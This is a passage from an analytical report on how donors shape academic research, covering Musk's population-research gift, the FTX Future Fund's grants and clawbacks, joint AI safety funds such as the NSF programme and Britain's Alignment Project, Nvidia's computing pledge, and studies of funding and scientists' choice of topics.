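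Even if economists could work out those effects, they would still need to decide whether a larger population is better in itself. On one view, the best population is the one with the most total wellbeing. A world of 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each has a total of 1,000 billion, and a world of 2,000 billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each has twice as much. On this view the second world is better, although every life in it is barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Those who prefer to maximise average wellbeing avoid it, but they must accept that a tiny population of very happy people can be better than a large one of slightly less happy people. Spears, who was a research affiliate of GPI, published a paper on the problem in 2021 with Greaves, MacAskill, Tarsney and others.

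The initiative's subjects closely match Musk's concerns. He has warned for years of a "population collapse", and its listed subjects include fertility, parenting and the future of population growth. He reportedly also helped to pay for a two-day conference on fertility that it ran. But he has dismissed the United Nations' projections as "utter nonsense" (quoted by Joe.My.God. from Bloomberg), while Spears and his colleagues have published projections in which birth rates rebound as well as ones in which they stay low. It is possible to worry about depopulation over several centuries without thinking that a collapse is near, but The College Fix presented the research in its headline as support for Musk.

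### Choosing researchers and changing their minds

A donor can change what a discipline publishes without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 economists each write one paper a year on population, and ten of them think depopulation is a serious danger. A donor gives those ten enough assistants and time to write three papers each. The share of papers that treat depopulation as a serious danger rises from 10% to 25% (30 out of 120), and someone new to the subject would easily mistake this for a shift in expert opinion.

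The Texas gift looks much more like this kind of selection than persuasion. The paper on the Repugnant Conclusion came out in the same year as the gift, and the one in *Demography* came out a year later. Academic papers take a long time to write and publish, so Spears was almost certainly working on population before he had Musk's money. To show that the gift changed his views, a critic would have to find conclusions he reversed afterwards.

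At Oxford, the donor and the researchers also agreed from the start. Greaves and MacAskill built their argument for strong longtermism partly on earlier work by Beckstead, who then investigated the first grant to GPI for Open Philanthropy. The grant didn't require GPI to study longtermism, and didn't need to with those people in charge. GPI chose that focus later the same year.

GPI's visitor programmes are better evidence of influence, because young researchers took up projects they might never have considered otherwise. The programmes changed what they worked on, at least for a summer, though not necessarily what they believed.

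Open Philanthropy could also reconsider its support for GPI before each of the five awards that followed the first. If Texas received its $10 million without conditions, Musk could not take the money back from a researcher who concluded that a smaller population would not be bad.

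## The FTX Future Fund and the loss of promised grants

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. By September the fund had announced about $160 million in grants and investments, more than Open Philanthropy had awarded in five years to the centres it supported at Berkeley and Georgetown. FTX went bankrupt in November. Some researchers never received the grants the fund had promised them, and others had to decide whether to return money they had already received.

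### Three ways to give money away quickly

The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) sets a first-year spending target of at least $100 million and allows for up to $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included safe AI, catastrophic biological risks and better institutions. Its staff especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far more than most university research groups could use.

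Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to both Oxford institutes, ran the fund, and William MacAskill was on its team of four, according to the FTX Future Fund.

The fund began with a three-week open call, which left very little time for academics who needed a university office to approve a budget. The call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the staff funded 69 of them, or about 4%.

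The second method was regranting, in which a fund gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the recipients. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's regranting program*, describe a first group of 21 part-time grant-makers, who typically each had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors. In *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program*, the FTX Future Fund's staff ask for people with good ideas that the staff would probably miss.

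Regrantors found projects and recommended them to the fund's staff, who checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the wider community, and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, with a bonus if it later supported the same project itself. Paying for volume gave regrantors a reason to spend more, though paying for quality worked against this. The fund kept the list of regrantors private, which spared them from being pestered but made it harder for outsiders to see who was funding whom.

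The third method was the traditional one, in which staff picked projects they already knew about. By mid-June the fund had made 262 awards worth about $132 million, and its first public update gives the split:

| Method | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Staff choice | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

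The new methods produced most of the awards, but the 25 awards that staff chose themselves accounted for more than half the money. Effective altruism received the most of any subject, at $34 million. Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and AI received $20 million.

Some of the largest grants went to organisations close to the people who ran the fund. Fortune (2022) reported grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement MacAskill co-founded, and $15 million to Longview, a grant-maker that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Such close ties put these recipients in a poor position to question where the fund's money came from.

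### What universities received

Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that university-linked research got more than $13 million, or 8% to 10% of what the fund had announced. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, won more than $100,000 each.

Howcroft describes one of these grants in detail, and *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Reevely, 2023) describes three at Canadian universities. The four grants total just over $1 million.

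| University | Purpose | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Collecting academics' forecasts of what new social programmes will achieve | $492,119 | Agreed in February 2023 to return it all |
| Ottawa | Germ-killing plastics | $250,000 | Did not say |
| Cambridge | A doctorate in the philosophy of computer science | $158,000 | The fund never paid |
| Western (Ontario) | Resilient food sources | $150,000 | Did not say |

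Stanford received far more from Bankman-Fried's companies and their foundation, about $5.5 million between November 2021 and May 2022. A university spokesperson said the gifts were largely for pandemic prevention and research (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The first gift came before the Future Fund opened, so not all of them were Future Fund grants.

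### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. American prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading company. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November according to Fortune, or 11 November according to Howcroft. They wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded it.

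An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* said that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive. If all of that was part of the $160 million in grants listed on the fund's website, the fund had paid out less than half of what it announced. But the total promised may have been higher, because the website lagged behind the fund's decisions.

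Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student, began his doctorate in October 2022 with a promise of $158,000, which would have covered his fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 for nearly three of the four years he needed. The money had not come by November, but he expected it in time for his first bill. After FTX collapsed, his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

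### How a bankrupt company can reclaim a gift

After a company goes bankrupt, its new managers gather what remains, called the bankruptcy estate, for the people it owes. They can add to the estate by reclaiming some of the payments the company made before it failed, which is known as a clawback. Howcroft cites a rule that covers payments in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant those since 13 August 2022.

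The American rule on fraudulent transfers covers older payments and suits gifts better. The estate can try to prove either that the company made a payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value while it was insolvent or in certain similar difficulties. The second ground applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong and the donor didn't intend fraud.

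Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million, has only $60 million left, and gives $10 million of that to a university. The customers could have recovered 60 cents of each dollar they were owed, but now they can recover only 50. If the university returns the gift, they can recover 60 cents again.

A donor receives nothing of equivalent value for a true gift, so a university can rarely defend itself against the estate's claim by pointing to what it gave in return. Under a research contract, it could at least argue that the company had received useful work. For a gift, the remaining dispute would be whether the company was insolvent on the day it paid. The estate has to prove insolvency separately for each gift, which makes small claims expensive to pursue.

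### Toronto's grant from award to repayment

The University of Toronto's grant was for the Social Science Prediction Platform. The platform's researchers collect economists' forecasts of the effects of policies, such as giving cash to poor families, and then compare the forecasts with the results. Eva Vivalt, one of the platform's leaders, later became director of the Global Priorities Institute.

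The fund listed the grant in June 2022. In November, after the bankruptcy, the university said it would meet any obligations from its dealings with FTX. In December FTX's new managers, led by the liquidation specialist John J. Ray III, published an email address for anyone who wanted to return money. On 5 February 2023 they asked recipients to return it by the end of the month and warned that they might sue those who refused. Three days later the university said it was returning the full sum.

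Toronto had little to gain from a legal fight. Half a million dollars is a small amount for a university of its size, and the fees could have used up much of it. The grant was large for the platform, though, and the researchers lost it even though nobody had accused them of anything.

Stanford took longer. In September 2023 the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who both taught at Stanford Law School. It alleged that his father had directed the gifts to Stanford but wanted to distance himself publicly from some of them because they were "too close to home". Fortune (2023) reports that, according to the lawsuit, a Stanford employee had asked whether to treat one donation as directed by the family. The parents' lawyers called the allegations of fraudulent transfers completely false. Stanford had already been talking to the estate's lawyers, and the day after the suit it promised to return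 all the gifts. They all predated the 90-day period, so that rule did not in practice limit what recipients would repay.

### Who else repaid, and how much

Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in a settlement to repay FTX's estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*. A commenter on the discussion thread *habryka’s quick takes* thought the American charity had probably concluded that it had no viable defence for keeping the 2022 money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another charity, announced that it had also returned all its FTX funds.

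GiveWell, which recommends charities that work on global health and poverty, received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and sent it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate later proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024 so that the estate would not pursue the charities. A professor with a single restricted grant would rarely have unrestricted funds to make such a payment.

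In July 2023 the FTX estate went to court to recover $71 million that it said FTX had spent on supposedly charitable purposes, including payments to life-science companies (Digital Money Box's *FTX Lawsuit Prompts Stanford University to Return $5.5 Million in Gifts*).

The best overall figures come from *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024). The court appointed Cleary to review the investigations into FTX. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes in its *FTX Examiner Report*, he writes that the estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. By May 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without litigation. The lawyers had started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering.

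That decision helped many of the Future Fund's grantees. Of its first 262 awards, 119 were below $50,000, and these totaled only about $2 million. Many small recipients still got letters demanding repayment and worried for months without knowing which grants the lawyers would pursue.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted more than thirty lawsuits filed within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and non-profits. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the deadline passed, apparently without an extension. American recipients should therefore be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed in writing to extend the deadline. Recipients abroad may have to wait longer. One grantee in New Zealand noted that the limit there is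 six years, though he doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers to pursue a small grant.

### Open Philanthropy's offer to stranded grantees

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their Future Fund money, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned applicants not to assume they would get anything, and limited the offer to biosecurity, AI risk and work to build the longtermist community. This excluded research on economic growth, institutions and relations between great powers, which the Future Fund had also supported.

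Under this offer, Open Philanthropy gave Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks perform on examples that were not in their training data. It also awarded $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other careers or projects.

Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a grant of $342,645 for the mathematician Lionel Levine's work on AI safety. Cornell had Future Fund grantees, but the grant's description does not mention FTX, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy made the grant to replace lost FTX funding.

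### Whether anyone could have protected themselves

In July 2022, the Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, the Oxford-based statistics website, whose staff decided against taking it during their checks on the donor. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on security against biological weapons. Neither would explain why. They may have noticed something wrong with FTX, or disliked the terms or the publicity.

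Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg, argued that nobody should expect charities and academics to detect a fraud that large investors had missed. Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had both backed FTX after far more research than a university gift office could do. He is right about the fraud, but some warning signs took no special expertise to notice. 1Day Sooner, a charity that works on pandemic preparedness, received a $25,000 grant in May 2022 from a company called North Dimension, which later turned out to be one of FTX's many bankrupt entities. An accountant who asks why a foundation's grant comes from an unfamiliar company may not uncover a crime, but will at least learn whose solvency the gift depends on.

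Bankman-Fried's fortune, $26 billion at its peak, was tied to his own cryptocurrency businesses, and the Future Fund had not disclosed any endowment. In contrast, the Future of Life Institute turned Vitalik Buterin's shiba inu tokens into cash, so a later fall in their price could not reduce the gift. A separate, diversified endowment would have protected Future Fund grantees against a fall in cryptocurrency prices but not against fraud, because the FTX estate could have tried to reclaim the endowment too.

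Universities' slower procedures did not stop Toronto and Stanford from accepting FTX's money, which in Stanford's case came from a family it knew well. Waiting to spend a gift after it arrives may be more useful. By November, 1Day Sooner had spent the $25,000 it received in May but none of the $350,000 it received in August, and it could hold that money until its legal position became clearer. A university that released a new donor's gift in yearly instalments would have the same advantage, though its researchers would have to wait for money that is usually sound.

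Kettnaker's case was different because the fund had paid him nothing. Oxford lets departments budget only for money they have received, so a department could not have relied on such a promise. If his college had applied a similar rule to students, he would not have had to leave a doctorate he had already begun, but he would still have had no way to pay for it.

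## Joint funds of governments, foundations and AI companies

The Future Fund's grantees depended on one man's fortune, whereas a joint fund combines public money with private donations. A public body runs the competition for grants, so an academic who wins one may never deal with the donors. Since 2023 the American and British governments have both run joint funds for AI safety. Several donors to the British fund build the AI systems that the research is about.

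### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", which have parts that learn from data, as self-driving cars do. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets out a budget of $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, with up to $1.5 million for each. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million of the total, a quarter, to regrant.

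The call lists only NSF officials as contacts, so outsiders cannot tell who drafted which part. It describes the programme as building on the joint goals of the NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and some of it reads as if people worried about advanced AI wrote it. The list of dangers includes systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and the methods it invites include inspecting the internal logic of trained models.

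The NSF ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. For software that helps a car spot pedestrians, raising the success rate from 98% to 99% would not qualify on its own, but enabling the software to detect fog unlike anything in its training data and slow the car down could qualify. Companies already have a commercial reason to improve accuracy, so the rule is a rough test of whether a grant funds work that would not otherwise be done.

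The NSF kept control of the selection and made all the awards itself. Its officers normally choose three to ten outside experts to review a proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process, read the proposals and the anonymised reviews, and later receive the project reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Open Philanthropy had far more influence over the 2015 competition, in which one of its advisers sat on the panel and argued for particular applicants.

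In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million. Eight concern robots, vehicles, power grids or learning methods for controlling them. One team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software. Two projects deal with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and one with detecting unfamiliar data. In the second round, NSF funded more work on control theory, including a three-year project by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech that began in October 2024 (listed by CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*).

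### What a quarter of the money bought

Open Philanthropy had no vote on the awards, but its influence over the subject was probably much greater than its quarter share of the funding. How much greater depends on what the NSF would have done alone. If the NSF would otherwise have spent only $3 million of its $15 million on this kind of research, Open Philanthropy's $5 million also redirected $12 million of public money. If the NSF would have spent the whole $15 million on it anyway, Open Philanthropy only made the programme a third larger. The NSF probably had some interest of its own, since Stuart Russell had already persuaded it to include language on AI safety in an earlier call.

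The reviewers and applicants then interpreted the subject in their own way. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove that a system behaves correctly) and the study of computer-controlled machines. The call for proposals made this likely because it asked for precise safety guarantees backed by rigorous evidence, which engineers who work on aircraft and robots have long had to provide. Researchers who work on chatbots agree little on what "safe" means. When the NSF's grantees met in Philadelphia in February 2025, the organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to broaden the discussion.

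Open Philanthropy described its grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The resulting programme funded AI safety research, but much of it was about keeping robots and cars within known limits. That work could still help with more powerful systems, and the programme brought in established engineers who might never have applied to a foundation associated with effective altruism.

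Coefficient Giving also gave up its usual 10% cap on overhead, since the NSF's call let universities charge their ordinary federal rates. At a university that charges 50% of direct costs, a million-dollar award leaves about $667,000 for research, far less than under the cap. In return, the NSF managed the review of proposals and publicly associated itself with the subject.

Companies can join such partnerships too. USC lists the bank Capital One and the chip-maker Intel among the NSF's partners in a programme of AI research institutes.

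### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. The fund opened with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total.

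More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* schedules the first decisions for 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline. If the institute kept to that timetable, its first reading must have been quick. That reading eliminated most of the applications, leaving a shortlist of 101, and the institute helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Grants went to 60 of them, which is fewer than 8% of all applications but about 59% of the shortlist.

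The winners came from eight countries. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. The institute wanted researchers from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for instance, are studying the rules and incentives that surround an AI system, including what it should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. None of this work depends on a particular company's products, which makes it less likely to offend a donor.

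Business Today quotes OpenAI as saying that its money does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The dates support this for the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its gift in February 2026, a day before the government announced the awards. The two sides may have been talking earlier, but OpenAI could have shaped the call or the pool of applicants only if it was involved by summer 2025. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and OpenAI's gift for about 12 more. The gift probably mainly let the institute fund good proposals it would otherwise have had to reject.

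OpenAI's statement applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund since its launch, before anyone applied. Future applicants will also know who the donors are and may avoid topics they expect the donors to dislike, even if the donors never see a proposal.

The fund's advisers have ties to both donors and recipients. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes an expert advisory board as leading the project. One member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant to develop an AI system with less capacity to pursue its own goals. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and a third works at Google DeepMind. According to the institute, reviewers and the moderation board made the decisions,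 so the advisers may have had no part in individual awards. Such ties are hard to avoid, as in the 2015 competition, but the fund should at least publish who stepped aside from which decision.

In February the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By mid-August the UK AI Security Institute had written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants, so there are no second-round awards. The first round had probably used up the money, since the institute reported awarding over £27 million. Academics who had spent the spring preparing proposals had to look elsewhere, but nobody lost a grant they had already won, whereas some researchers did after FTX collapsed.

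### Nvidia's gift of computing

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged Britain computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The resources are for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. Nvidia says that "a proportion" will go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London), and that most will go to other British researchers.

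UKRI, the main public funder of British research, launched BOLD and SOFAIR, so Nvidia's gift will supplement public money without going through a public competition. Nvidia values its gift at $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. That is more than the Alignment Project awarded in its entire first round.

A grant of computing steers research more than a cash grant of the same value. Suppose a laboratory that wins $1 million in cash would spend $800,000 on salaries and $200,000 on computing. If it receives $1 million of computing instead, the first $200,000 is as good as cash, because the laboratory would have bought that much anyway. It can use the other $800,000 only for more or larger experiments, and it still has to find money for salaries. Its staff therefore have a reason to choose experiments on large models, which the grant makes cheap,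 over work in mathematics, philosophy or law, which costs as much as before.

The gift may also tie researchers to the donor's technology. Nvidia plans for some of the research to use OpenShell, its software for running agents securely, and Sentry, one of its technical designs. A student who uses one company's tools throughout a doctorate may well keep using them afterwards. Researchers who report a weakness in OpenShell will be criticising a product of the company that provides their computing.

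Some of the money may return to Nvidia, because Nvidia will pay for access through British cloud companies in its partner network, which have Nvidia chips in their data centres. Nvidia took a £500 million stake in one British data-centre company, Nscale, in September 2025 (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia To Invest £2 Billion In UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut*). It has not yet chosen the suppliers or agreed the terms, so it is too early to say whether Nscale will benefit.

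The gift is partly at odds with the two laboratories' aims. The University of Oxford (2026) announced that BOLD would move beyond "training ever-larger neural networks on increasingly vast datasets", and SOFAIR's researchers will look for designs that run on widely available hardware. If they succeed, AI developers may need fewer of Nvidia's most expensive chips. A large supply of free computing also makes it less urgent to find methods that need less of it. But researchers must test a new method at a realistic scale before anyone will adopt it, and few universities can afford to. BOLD's founding director, Jakob Foerster, welcomed the gift as a way to explore more transparent approaches to AI.

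Nvidia's rival AMD has also offered BOLD up to £5 million of support for its first 18 months, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*. The University of Oxford expects this to include cloud services and hardware. AMD's offer is much smaller than Nvidia's pledge, but it could help BOLD's staff avoid building everything around one company's chips.

### When donors build the systems under study

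An AI company has a lot to lose from some research on AI safety, since a finding could delay a product or give legislators a reason to restrict it. The company can protect itself without interfering with anyone's results by funding honest scientists whose views already suit it, as Musk seems to have done in Texas. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Because funding leads to publications and promotion, the funded scientists gradually become more prominent than their colleagues.

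They also describe how companies fund research that draws attention to other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how a lack of exercise contributes to obesity. Exercise does matter, but the studies also distracted people from sugar. An AI company could similarly fund research on how to control much more powerful future systems and leave others to study the harm its present products do. Or it could fund research on technical solutions but not on whether companies should build such systems more slowly. All of these subjects deserve study, so nobody would have to falsify results.

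The comparison with soft drinks has limits, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples from tobacco, sugar and social media, where companies wanted to play down harm. The Alignment Project's donors are paying for research that assumes their future products could be dangerous. They also need it to succeed, because an AI system that its own makers cannot control is a poor product. I therefore expect bias mainly in which dangers and remedies they fund, and less in whether researchers acknowledge that a danger exists. The NSF workshop's participants saw a different problem with relying on companies. They argued that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to profit from, which gives governments a reason to pay for it.

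*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. A public body that wants reviewers without such ties will have few to choose from. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by these companies are cited more than others, and cite one another and recent work more. The funding could cause these differences, but companies may also choose researchers who already write influential papers in fast-moving subjects.

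Companies also control access to their models. A researcher who wants to study how a commercial system behaves usually needs the developer's permission, and often its credits to run the system at scale. Even if a public body chooses the project fairly, it may be unable to guarantee that access. Control over access may matter more than the selection of grants, since a company could reduce a critic's access without the fund's approval.

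### How to tell whether the safeguards work

The main safeguard in both joint funds is that a public body decides who gets the money. Having several donors also protects the Alignment Project, which could lose any one of them and continue. The NSF barred the donors' staff from submitting proposals and required researchers to acknowledge the donors in their publications. By contrast, the AI companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, announces the awards of the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology.

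These rules make direct interference harder, but donors might still influence the choice of projects in other ways. The Alignment Project could test this with records it presumably already has. Suppose 20 of its 101 shortlisted proposals could have produced results embarrassing to a donor. If the reviewers treated them like the others, about 12 would have won grants. Nine grants could easily be due to chance, but five would be very hard to explain that way. Those proposals might also have been clearly worse, and an outsider would need to see the reviewers' scores to judge that.

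This test would miss the proposals that nobody wrote, so the fund could also ask unsuccessful and potential applicants, anonymously, whether they had avoided a topic because of the donors. A single critical paper would show only that criticism was possible, so the fund could follow grant recipients for several years and compare those who criticised a donor's products with those who did not. If the critics published on time, kept their access to models and won further grants about as often as the others, the safeguards would look sound.

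The most important details of Nvidia's pledge are not yet settled. Researchers would be freer if an independent panel allocated the computing power, the agreement let them publish without approval, and they could exchange part of their allocation for salaries or another company's chips.

### The larger gifts for AI in general

Donors have given universities far more for AI in general than for AI safety. The table compares the funds above with large gifts listed by Observer, excluding three from 2025.

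| Source | Recipient | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Dell | University of Texas at Austin | $750 million | A research campus with a hospital designed around AI |
| Nvidia | British researchers | $250 million in computing | Safety and security of AI agents |
| Mark and Mary Stevens | University of Southern California | $200 million | AI research in many disciplines |
| Jensen and Lori Huang's foundation | Universities and research institutes | $108 million in computing | Open science and AI research |
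| A group of technology donors | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $100 million | A college of computing and AI |
| Joe and Rika Mansueto | University of Chicago | $50 million | Posts for scholars in many fields |
| Alignment Project | 60 projects in eight countries | £27 million (about $36 million) | Alignment research |
| A group led by Tom Secunda | Binghamton University | $30 million | A centre for responsible AI |
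| NSF and Open Philanthropy | American researchers | $20 million | Safe learning-enabled systems |

The six general gifts total about $1.24 billion, roughly 34 times the Alignment Project's awards. The Dells gave most of that, and much of their gift will go to a hospital, scholarships and student housing. Some of the other gifts cover subjects close to safety. Wisconsin's priorities include trust and fairness, and Binghamton's centre is meant to help make AI secure and transparent. The OpenAI Foundation is not among the donors, though a list of large gifts would miss any smaller university grants it made.

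The general gifts also last longer. The NSF and the Alignment Project funded projects lasting a few years, while Wisconsin plans 50 new faculty posts and Chicago hopes to recruit and support 20 scholars with money from the Mansuetos and other donors. A professor hired in 2026 may supervise students for 30 years and change subjects many times. If a few of those 70 people took up AI safety, they could do more for the field than another round of short grants, although none of these donors would have asked them to.

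## What studies show about gifts, matching, naming and the choice of research topics

No one seems to have systematically studied how donors have affected existential-risk centres. The closest evidence comes from studies of scientists in medicine, energy and engineering, and from tests of fundraising letters on ordinary donors. This research has found that money earmarked for a topic can move scientists towards it, though often only for a few years, and that an offer to match gifts can persuade some people to give. Hardly anyone has measured what happens when a university names an institute after a donor.

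### How much research donors pay for

Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, estimated that philanthropy provides almost 30% of what the top 50 American research universities spend on research each year. She added two categories from the NSF's statistics for 2009: $2.4 billion from foundations and similar bodies, and $4.3 billion from the universities' own funds, which she attributes largely to individual gifts and endowment income. The sum is 27% of the $24.9 billion total.

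Murray's estimate may well be too high, although she calls it a lower bound. The universities' own $4.3 billion includes overhead that sponsors didn't cover, and a university can pay for that from other income as well as from gifts. Without this category, the donors' share falls to about 10%.

Later researchers had better records. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024), in *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, used American tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants worth $208 billion. They found that non-profits had recently given research institutions about $30 billion a year. But only 30% to 40% of donors' gifts to universities are earmarked for research. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, put philanthropic research funding at universities and non-profits at $21.5 billion in 2021.

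Existential risk is a tiny part of this. The roughly $120 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to its Berkeley and Georgetown centres between 2016 and 2021 averages $20 million a year, or about 0.1% of Conn and colleagues' figure. Findings about American philanthropy in general may not apply to these donors, and one clearly doesn't. Murray found that most donors add money to subjects the government already supports well. Medicine received 57% of large individual gifts, compared with 35% of federal funding, while the physical sciences received 4% of the gifts and 14% of the federal money. Donors to existential-risk research mostly looked for subjects that the government had neglected.

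Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, did something similar for the search for intelligent life on other planets. He and Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, gave more than $30 million for a telescope between 2002 and 2010. Public money covered part of the telescope's running costs, and when California and the federal government cut their support, Allen had to pay more or risk wasting what he had already given.

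Shekhtman and colleagues found that the top 200 funders in American science philanthropy, 0.3% of the total, gave 66% of the money. Madsen studied almost 120,000 grants from 22 Danish and British funders for his dissertation and found that the funders had similar priorities and judged applications in similar ways, so their money tended to go to the same people and topics. A centre that finds a second funder may therefore be more secure but not much freer to choose what it studies.

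Funders also tend to stay with the same recipients. In the American data, 69% of funding relationships continued a year later, and those that had already lasted seven years had nearly a 90% chance of continuing for another. If that chance stayed at 90%, only about 59% of those relationships would last five more years without a break (0.9⁵).

Even that is probably too optimistic for a research centre, because the tax forms record only which university received a grant, not which centre. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CSET but kept paying for its separate fellowship at Georgetown, the relationship would have counted as continuing.

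### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers, provides some of the best evidence on whether money changes what scientists study. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children.

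Winners of these grants might differ from losers in many ways, so Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated how much money would compensate scientists for changing direction, based on which grants they chose to apply for. He puts the price of a 30% change at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Changes of that size are not unusual in his data.

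Even a small change of topic can require much more grant money. In his online appendix, Myers measures how similar two projects are by the topics they share, giving rare topics more weight. In one of his examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an easy next project. A vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be a slightly bigger step, about average for an NIH applicant. Myers estimates that a scientist would want about four times as much expected grant money to take the bigger step. If the easy project offered a 10% chance of $500,000, or $50,000 in expectation, the scientist would want $200,000 in expectation for the bigger step.

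Scientists mostly apply to funding calls close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work is closest to a call affects the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

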